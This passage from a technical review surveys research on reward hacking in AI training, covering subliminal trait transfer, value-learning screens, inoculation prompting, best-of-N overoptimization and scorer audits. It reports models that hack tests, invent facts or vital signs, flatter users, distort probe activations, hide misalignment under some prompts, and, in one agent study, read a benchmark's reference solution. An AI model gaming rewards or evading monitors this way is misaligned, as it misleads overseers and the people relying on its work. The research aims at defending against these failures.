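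They also proved that a student's first small step of imitation can't point away from the teacher's change. The reason is easiest to see with a squared-error loss. Let δ be the small change that gave the teacher its trait, and J the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. The student's first gradient step is proportional to JᵀJδ, and its dot product with the teacher's change is

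δ · JᵀJδ = ‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore moves partly in the direction of the change that gave the teacher its trait, whichever of the teacher's outputs it imitates, unless that change had no effect on those outputs.

Later work disagrees about how robust the effect is. Most open-model experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest when this addition was of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the prompt. One student trained to prefer wolves mentioned them in 50% of responses under the system prompt used in training but in only 13% without it, close to the original 9%.

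Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, report results that contradict the title of the paper discussed above. They found transfer in a small model, Pythia-160M, when they trained all of its weights. They also found much weaker transfer between models with different initialisations, training data and architectures. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students acquired a stronger preference than any control student, and the median increase among those students was 35 percentage points. When both the initialisation and the order of the training data differed, only 19% of students did so, with a median increase of 0.8 percentage points.

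Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies. In the Pythia models, these sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer. A filter that examines one example at a time is unlikely to catch this signal, because it exists only in the statistics of the whole dataset. Intervening while the teacher writes the data may work better. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), removing a single direction from the teacher's activations at that stage eliminated nearly all of the effect. A trait that does get through can fade only slowly, as *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) found in chains of models, each trained on the output of the one before.

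In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model that writes the attempts is almost identical to the one that learns from them, so δ is close to zero and there is little to transmit. The risk is greater when the attempts come from a replay buffer, a differently prompted model or a checkpoint that has already learned to hack. Pipelines like Tencent's, which fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on filtered attempts from a version trained by reinforcement learning, closely match the conditions for subliminal learning. Hacking may pass through such a pipeline, but this is an inference that the experiments on numbers and school mathematics do not settle.

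### Forecasting what an experience would teach

Screening rules normally judge an attempt by what it contains. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, judge an experience by what the system would become after learning from it. Their method, MCVL, works with the older kind of reinforcement learning that stores single transitions in a replay buffer. When a new transition brings an unexpected reward, the software does the following:

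1. It makes two copies of the system and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new transition in its buffer and one without.
2. It runs both copies in the environment, or in a model of it, and scores their behaviour using the current system's own estimates of reward and future value, which stay frozen during the comparison.
3. It stores the transition only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other.

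In one test, the system had to push a box upward, but each step onto a faulty cell gave it 5 points and moved the box down. A copy that learned from this reward spent its time on the faulty cell. The frozen estimates came from earlier experience without the fault, so they gave this behaviour a low score, and the software rejected the transition. Across four small grid worlds and three simulated robots, with ten runs each, MCVL performed about as well as a system trained on the true reward, while ordinary training led to hacking.

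Three variants of the method were less effective. Rejecting every surprising reward also stopped hacking, but it removed useful experience, and performance stayed below the optimum. Comparing the system before and after a single gradient step did not reliably prevent hacking, because behaviour changed only after the value estimates already favoured the hack. Storing rejected transitions with a large negative reward worked less well than discarding them. The forecast copies also learned from these penalties and avoided the hack, so the comparison no longer showed where a new transition would lead. A penalty can therefore make a monitor less informative even if nothing is trying to evade it.

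Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the estimated score is always within ε of the true one, accepting a transition lowers the forecast's true performance by at most 2ε. The bound applies to each decision separately, so small losses could add up over many decisions. The method also needs initial data without hacks. Without such data, it led to as much hacking as ordinary training. If the frozen estimates already give high scores to the wrong behavior, the test will accept that behavior.

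MCVL has not been shown to work for language models, and training two copies for every suspicious rollout would take a lot of compute. Even on simulated robots, its checks made training take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. The influence scores of Shu and colleagues need much less compute. They predict the effect of a single training step by comparing a rollout's gradient with that of a validation set. The single-step check failed in MCVL, which is a reason for caution, but influence scores may not fail in the same way, because a policy gradient changes behaviour directly instead of through value estimates.

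### Changing the prompt instead of the data

The perfect-labels experiment made hacking worse by sampling under a permissive prompt and training under a neutral one. *Recontextualization* uses the same mechanism in the opposite direction. Developers sample attempts under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then train the model on them as if they were responses to a more permissive prompt. In the formula above, the first term is then lower than the second for any habit that the stricter prompt suppresses, including habits that no monitor was built to detect. The model learns to behave well even when the prompt permits misbehaviour.

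*Inoculation prompting*, one of the four methods that Bhalla and colleagues tested, means asking the model for the bad behaviour during training only. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested it with supervised fine-tuning in four settings. To keep models from learning to hack tests, for example, their training prompts asked for code that works only on the given test cases. The method made models learn less of the unwanted behaviour without substantially reducing the skills they gained. Prompts that drew out more of the behaviour before training gave better protection, so researchers can compare candidate prompts without training a model on each one.

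Reinforcement learning is a harder case because the prompt also affects the attempts. The model hacks more during training and the reward reinforces the hacks, so the method works only if the model learns to hack when asked and not otherwise. In *Steering RL Training*, some models trained this way rarely hacked once the researchers removed the prompt, while others hacked almost as much as models trained with no intervention. The prompt that reduced hacking most also harmed coding performance most. The post cites Anthropic research in which inoculation during reinforcement learning stopped hacking from spreading into broader misalignment, but a model could avoid broader misalignment and still hack its tests.

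*Countdown-Code* compared these methods on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to hack from its fine-tuning data. Inoculation and penalties both brought hacking below 20%. Inoculation did so faster, but it also reduced honest success early in training, and the model only partly recovered. With penalties, honest success kept improving. Removing the hacks from the fine-tuning data before reinforcement learning worked best, and kept hacking near zero for the whole run.

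Inoculation can also hide a habit from evaluators. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, reduced the broad misalignment caused by insecure code by telling the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 models trained this way, and they again gave misaligned answers under several of the system prompts it tried, including harmless ones. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, the transfer of animal preferences similarly depended on the prompt. A low rate of misbehavior under one prompt is therefore weak evidence that training has removed the habit.

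### When to use each method

A penalty suits hacks that a program can detect reliably. It discourages everything that accompanies the hack, such as replacing the tests, while screening can leave those habits wrongly associated with success. The penalty must be large enough that hacks, including those the monitor misses, earn less on average than honest failures.

Screening works better than a penalty when the monitor is a probe on the model being trained, because a penalty teaches the model to distort the activations that the probe reads. Screening also interferes less with learning when the monitor often flags honest work, as long as enough attempts remain. Removing hacks from fine-tuning data before training is easy and effective, but the filter should check the reasoning as well as the result, and the training prompt should encourage hacking at least as much as the sampling prompt did.

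*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* tested part of this advice on two other tasks. The researchers made the monitors more sensitive and replaced some hard problems with easier ones. They screened attempts with probes and with a more capable model as the judge. In the medical task, the model could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. The rate of such agreement fell by 22 percentage points with the probe and 23 with the judge, in both cases to about the level of models trained without the flawed reward.

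In the other task, the model wrote short biographies under a reward that gave too much weight to detail, and it learned to invent facts. The improved judge cut this behaviour by 86 points, but the probe cut it by only 9 because it detected about 30% of the inventions that emerged in training. Screening and easier problems slightly worsened the probe's results, so neither is a safe default when a monitor misses most of the misbehaviour it should catch.

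Changing the prompt is most useful when developers can describe a bad habit but can't detect it reliably. Recontextualization suits this case better than inoculation when the model generates its own attempts, because recontextualization makes hacks rarer during training, while inoculation makes them more common. This is an inference from the direction of the two effects, not the result of a direct comparison.

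## How selection criteria are gamed

A selection criterion only approximates what developers want. An answer checker accepts lucky guesses, and a judge may give too much credit to text that looks more complete. Selecting strongly for high scores can fail in three ways. Even if the model never changes, the selector can pick attempts whose scores are too high. If developers train on those attempts, the model learns to produce more like them. And a model that has learned what the criterion rewards could act to satisfy it without doing what the developers wanted.

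Experiments provide good evidence for the first two failures. For the third, they show that information about a grader can change a model's behaviour, but they have not yet shown that models try to get their attempts past a selection rule.

### Why the winner is overrated

Suppose an attempt's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error averages zero over all attempts, but not over the winners, because a large positive error helps an attempt to win. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected split:

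E[quality | score] = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

When quality and error have equal variances, each makes up half of the winner's score. The last column of the table adds a scoring flaw that gives 10 extra points to one attempt in 1,000, regardless of its quality.

| N | Winner's average score | Of which quality | Of which error | Winner's quality, with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
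| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 1.07 |
| 100,000 | 6.20 | 3.10 | 3.10 | 1.77 |

Without the flaw, the winner's quality and the error in its score both grow with N. A larger N still helps, though the score rises twice as much as quality does. With the flaw, quality falls once N is large enough that groups regularly include a flawed attempt. A group of 100 contains one about 10% of the time, and a group of 1,000 about 63% of the time. That attempt nearly always wins, and its quality is no better than average.

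Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. They also state a theorem that, under best-of-N, true quality can change direction at most once as N grows. The last column is a counterexample, because quality rises, falls and then rises again as selection begins to choose among many flawed attempts, so the theorem needs a further condition on how quality varies with the score. (The theorem covers only bounded quality, but capping quality at a high value would leave the pattern intact.) A single peak followed by a decline is still the usual result in experiments.

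### Why heavy-tailed errors are worse

The flaw in the table is always worth 10 points, but if errors have no typical maximum size, more sampling keeps turning up bigger ones. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

If quality and error are both normal, as above, a score of 6 most likely comes from a quality of 3 and an error of 3. That is about 8,000 times as likely as a quality of 0 and an error of 6, so a very high score is good evidence of quality. If the error instead exceeds x with probability 1/x², the largest of 100 errors is typically around 10 and the largest of 10,000 is around 100, while the best quality rises only from about 2.5 to 3.9. The top score then almost always belongs to the attempt with the largest error.

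Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when a score measures quality with some error, the effect of selecting for high scores depends on the tails of the error and of quality. Suppose the error is independent of quality. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, then as developers raise the score required for selection, the average quality of the selected attempts returns to the average for all attempts. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the selected attempts instead grows without bound.

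A KL penalty does not solve the problem. In the example where an error exceeds x with probability 1/x², raising the chance of an error above 1,000 from one in a million to one in a thousand adds at least 1 point to the average score but only about 0.006 nats of divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that when scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average score with arbitrarily little divergence from the original model, while being no better than that model.

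Kwa and colleagues then examined two reward models. On 16,000 texts written by a chat model, the scores of the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, looked approximately normal. A search for adversarial inputs found some with higher scores, but these were extremely improbable. Writing the best of them 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring because they suggest that errors in those models are light-tailed, but the evidence is limited. The guarantees for light tails also assume that error is independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues doubt holds in practice.

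Limiting the score to a fixed range prevents this failure. Right-or-wrong rewards already have such a limit, so an attempt that exploits a flawed test can score as high as an honest success but no higher. When the two tie, selecting by score does not favor the honest attempt.

### More candidates for robots and agents

Two studies from November 2026 tested best-of-N selection without training the model, and got different results. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements for a simulated robot. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short sequences of actions. A physics simulator predicted their outcomes, and the robot carried out the sequence with the best combined score for safety and progress.

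The researchers deliberately added errors to those predictions. In some runs, object positions were off by random errors of about 10 cm. In others, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. An accurate simulator then rescored each chosen action. As N increased from 5 to 75, the number of chosen actions that were unsafe but that the flawed simulator had predicted to be safe rose from 17 to 50 with the weak arm and from 16 to 42 with the strong one.

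With position errors, the count rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75 under a rule that considered only actions predicted to be safe. This comparison is less clean because the count at N = 5 leaves out 268 decisions in which the rule found no such action, whereas at N = 75 it always found one. Those decisions were probably riskier than most, so they may account for part of the increase.

More candidates still helped a little overall. Across 60 tasks and all three kinds of error, safe completion rose from 43.8% with one candidate to 47.0% with 75, compared with 49.8% with an accurate simulator. Violations of safety constraints fell from 10.3% to 9.1%, compared with 4.5% with an accurate simulator. But results got worse on some groups of tasks. In one group that involved simulated human hands, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. Khattar and colleagues picked out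 such groups after seeing the results, so these cases show that adding candidates can make results worse, but not how often it does.

Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, found almost no gaming in agents that work through the command line. At every turn, one model proposed four or eight actions and a second, more capable model chose the one most likely to make progress. Pass rates on 89 tasks rose by 3 to 8 percentage points. A judge with access to the tests and reference solutions labelled 17 of 2,300 passing attempts as reward hacks. The rate was 0.9% without selection and 0.7% with it, and no setting differed significantly from its baseline.

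Two differences could explain the contrast. The robot study used a scorer with errors built in, while the agents had a capable selector that could read and reason about each proposal. The robot study also used up to 75 candidates instead of eight, which gives rare errors more chances to appear. But the agents' selector chose at every turn, and attempts averaged 34 to 41 turns, so the total selection pressure was greater than in a single choice among eight candidates.

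The selector also had no access to the final tests, so an action that tampered with them was no more likely to be selected unless it also looked like progress. In the robot study, selection relied directly on the flawed predictions.

The two studies also counted different things. The robot study counted an error whenever the simulator predicted that an unsafe action was safe. The agent study counted only hacks, so it left out overrated actions that led to honest failures. In one failed attempt, for example, the selector accepted a submission because the agent's own check had passed. The low rate of hacking therefore doesn't show that the selector rarely overrated actions. The baseline had only four hacks among 430 passing attempts, so the comparison could easily miss a doubling of the rate. The judge and one of the selectors were also versions of the same model, so they could share blind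 spots.

### When optimization outruns the score

Gao and colleagues provided the classic measurements of how true quality changes as selection gets harder. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the curves fitted these formulas:

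best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)  reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. If the gain peaked at N = 32, where the usual best-of-N formula gives 2.5 nats, it would fall to zero at 10 nats, or about N = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

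"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the β term mainly to *extremal* Goodhart effects, in which optimization produces kinds of text that the proxy never saw in training. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the proxy's training data, but stop being better beyond a certain length. Larger proxies had smaller values of β. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping optimization earlier, and did not improve the true score at a given divergence. Reinforcement learning also diverged much further from the initial model than best-of-N did for a similar change in scores, so divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods.

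In an update with current models, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much preference data a given amount of optimization requires. For normally distributed rewards they prove that

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of true reward, K the allowed divergence, M the number of comparisons behind the proxy, and p the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the second term, further optimization can't raise this ceiling. The divergence of best-of-N grows with log N, so the useful N grows at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

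They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain followed √(log M) closely (R² = 0.992 for the smallest proxy), though log M fitted almost as well (0.990). Either way, returns diminish steeply. Raising √(log M) by 41% requires squaring M, the number of comparisons, for example from 600 to 360,000.

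Training makes the errors more common and more likely to win. Suppose developers in the earlier example fine-tune the model on the best of every 100 attempts. About 10% of these winners have the flaw, compared with 0.1% of ordinary attempts. If the model reproduces that share, nearly every group of 100 in the next round contains a flawed attempt, which wins. The first round of selection can therefore look fairly safe even though nearly all the winners in the second are flawed.

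In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model write notes from conversations between doctors and patients. A judge scored the notes for completeness but overrated those containing plausible, invented vital signs. Another model revised the judge's instructions after seeing eight ordinary notes with reference ratings, but ordinary notes rarely contain such inventions. Completeness scores rose throughout training against the revised judge, while the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8%.

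The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes padding, sycophancy and invented reasoning as complementary ways for a model's score to diverge from its true quality. Suppressing one may therefore leave the others to widen the gap.

### When a model understands the criterion

Gao and colleagues thought the models in their experiments were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, but warned that their curves might break down once models became capable enough. Models are now far more capable, but few experiments isolate this failure. The closest is the study of o3 checkpoints by Højmark and colleagues, described earlier, in which the model's code came to depend more on information about its grader, though that experiment did not involve a selection rule.

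One of the 17 hacks in the agent study involved reasoning about grading, which came from the selector rather than the agent. The selector chose a command that tried to reach the benchmark's public code, reasoning that the code probably defined the expected answer. It kept choosing similar commands until the agent had read the reference solution. Bhandari and colleagues found that the agent retrieved the benchmark's own solution in only one of 1,870 passing attempts under selection.

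If models acted on an understanding of the criterion, some protections would weaken. A small N, for example, limits how often rare errors turn up by chance, but it would give little protection against a model that can produce an overrated attempt on the first try.

### Softer selection

A simple defence is to rely less on the highest score. Soft best-of-N picks attempt i with probability proportional to exp(β · scoreᵢ). At β = 0 the choice is uniformly random, and as β grows it approaches ordinary best-of-N. Like the quantilizers discussed earlier, it can choose an attempt below the top score.

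In the robot study, moderate softening at N = 75 raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% with the weak arm and from 47.8% to 52.2% with the strong one. Violations fell by two to three percentage points in both cases. With position errors, the best setting raised safe completion only from 44.5% to 45.8%. No value of β was best for every kind of error.

Soft selection gives little protection against a very large error. Suppose a group of 1,000 contains one flawed attempt that scores 10, and the other scores follow the table's assumptions. At β = 1, soft selection picks the flawed attempt about 89% of the time. Reducing N works better here because most smaller groups contain no flawed attempt.

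Softer selection adds almost no computation, but developers need some measurements of true quality to choose its strength. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm uses such measurements to find the best strength. They also propose setting N to 1 plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution, which leaves only one number to tune. When scores are uniformly distributed, this method comes within 0.007 nats of the best possible trade-off between score and divergence.

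*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) takes a pessimistic approach, based on the idea that reward models make their worst errors on unfamiliar responses. Results with its method kept improving as N grew, while results with ordinary best-of-N improved and then declined. The paper criticises an earlier method as too cautious because it rejected good responses that were only slightly unusual.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) train on only the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring attempts, because their reward model was least reliable in the middle of its range (*Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*). The reward explained 95% of the variation in actual scores among the kept attempts, compared with 89% without a filter and 45% when they kept only the best. Part of this difference arises because a correlation looks stronger over a wider range of scores. The method also improved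 results on three programming benchmarks by 0.7% to 10%. Those benchmarks measure correctness, so the effect on other habits is unknown.

### Labelling what training would favour

Correcting a judge with expert labels works only if the labelled examples include its mistakes. If one attempt in 1,000 has a flaw, 100 randomly chosen attempts miss it 90% of the time. The method of Dandapanthula and colleagues, *envelope sampling*, looks for mistakes where training would find them:

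1. Developers optimize a copy of the model against the uncorrected judge, so that it produces more of whatever the judge overrates.
2. They sample outputs from this copy and keep each with a probability that is higher for rarer outputs, so that one common error does not crowd out the others.
3. Experts label the kept outputs, and the developers use the labels to correct the judge.
4. The developers train the original model against the corrected judge.

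In the note-taking experiment, eight notes chosen this way kept the share of the model's notes with three or more invented vital signs at 1.0%, compared with 19.8% when the eight were ordinary notes. The reference rating of overall quality was 0.658, compared with 0.563 with ordinary notes and 0.651 before training.

In a second experiment, on sycophancy, the model answered trivia questions after a user had expressed a wrong belief, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model originally gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. When the judge was corrected with 256 labels on ordinary answers, optimizing against it still produced more than 33% wrong answers. With the same number of envelope labels, the rate was 2.1%. Dandapanthula and colleagues calculated these rates from the model's probabilities for two possible answers and did not train a model, so the experiment gives good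 evidence about which answers to label but only weak evidence about how training would change sycophancy.

The method requires few labels, but it needs an extra optimization run against a judge that developers know may be wrong. Its guarantee assumes that the judge is already fairly accurate, which developers usually can't verify. In the note-taking experiment, GPT-5.6 supplied the reference ratings in place of physicians, so the results don't yet show how well the method works with real experts.

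### Frozen and separate scorers

A frozen scorer, like the one in Prasad and colleagues' hallucination experiments, makes the same errors throughout training. In the 2022 experiments, the gold score fell even though the proxies stayed fixed throughout optimization.

Developers can instead retrain the scorer on fresh attempts as the model changes. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new scorer for each, raises the final gold score by β · d · log k. They did not test this result, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. The gain comes from correcting the scorer's errors on unfamiliar text, but ordinary noise in the score remains. Each round also needs new human comparisons and another stage of training.

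A separate, more capable model worked well as the selector in the agent study, but the whole process used 3.6 to 8.7 times as many tokens as the baseline. Keeping the selector separate is not enough during training, because in the coding experiments described earlier, judges that took no part in training also lost accuracy as the model's responses changed. Training against a detector can also teach a model to avoid detection while keeping the behaviour the detector targets.

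### Several criteria

Averaging the scores of several independent scorers reduces the error. Under the table's assumptions, the highest-scoring of 100 attempts has an average quality of 1.77 with one scorer and 2.05 with two. But if the scorers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging any number of them can't raise this above 2.05, the level that two independent scorers reach.

The robot study shows how seemingly different criteria can share an error. Safety and progress were separate scores, but both came from the same simulator's faulty predictions. Filtering out actions predicted to be unsafe therefore could not remove unsafe actions that had been wrongly predicted to be safe.

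Khattar and colleagues also tried tuning the weights of the two scores to maximize true reward. This helped in the group with simulated human hands but reduced safe completion with the weak arm from 54.2% to 48.8%. With position errors, the fitted weight on safety was zero, and violations rose slightly. Tuning a combination for its average result can therefore remove the criterion developers most wanted as a safeguard.

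Disagreement between scorers can also be a warning sign of reward hacking. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces the reward wherever several value estimates or several annotators disagree. This cut reward hacking by up to 93.6%, but the tests used grid worlds and simulated robots with artificial annotators. For language models, Aouad and colleagues cite a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that groups of reward models reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. The method can't help when all the scorers confidently make the same mistake. Each extra scorer also adds to the work of scoring an attempt.

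### Audits on measures kept out of selection

Finding errors in a score that guides selection requires a separate measure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends evaluating the finished system with human judgements not used in training, adversarial prompts, safety tests and checks of calibration. In the medical notes study, completeness rose whichever set of labels the researchers used to correct the judge. Only by separately counting invented vital signs did they find that one of the models had learned to fabricate.

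Bhandari and colleagues used a language model to check 360 attempts by their agents for 28 kinds of bad behaviour. Selection reduced the share of attempts that repeated a failed action by 14 to 18 percentage points. Even among failed attempts, the average number of bad behaviours fell from 3.9 to 2.7 for one model and from 8.9 to 6.8 for the other. These are changes in the behaviour of the model and selector together, not of the model alone.

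The main drawback of an audit is the number of attempts it needs. An audit needs about 2,300 independent attempts from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in hacking from 1% to 2% at the usual 5% significance level. Audits of rare behaviour are therefore expensive, especially when they need experts.

An audit also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a developer audits ten equally good checkpoints and releases the one with the best result, that result will be too favourable by about 1.5 standard errors on average. The audit has become a selection criterion, so the developer needs fresh data to get an unbiased estimate for the released model.
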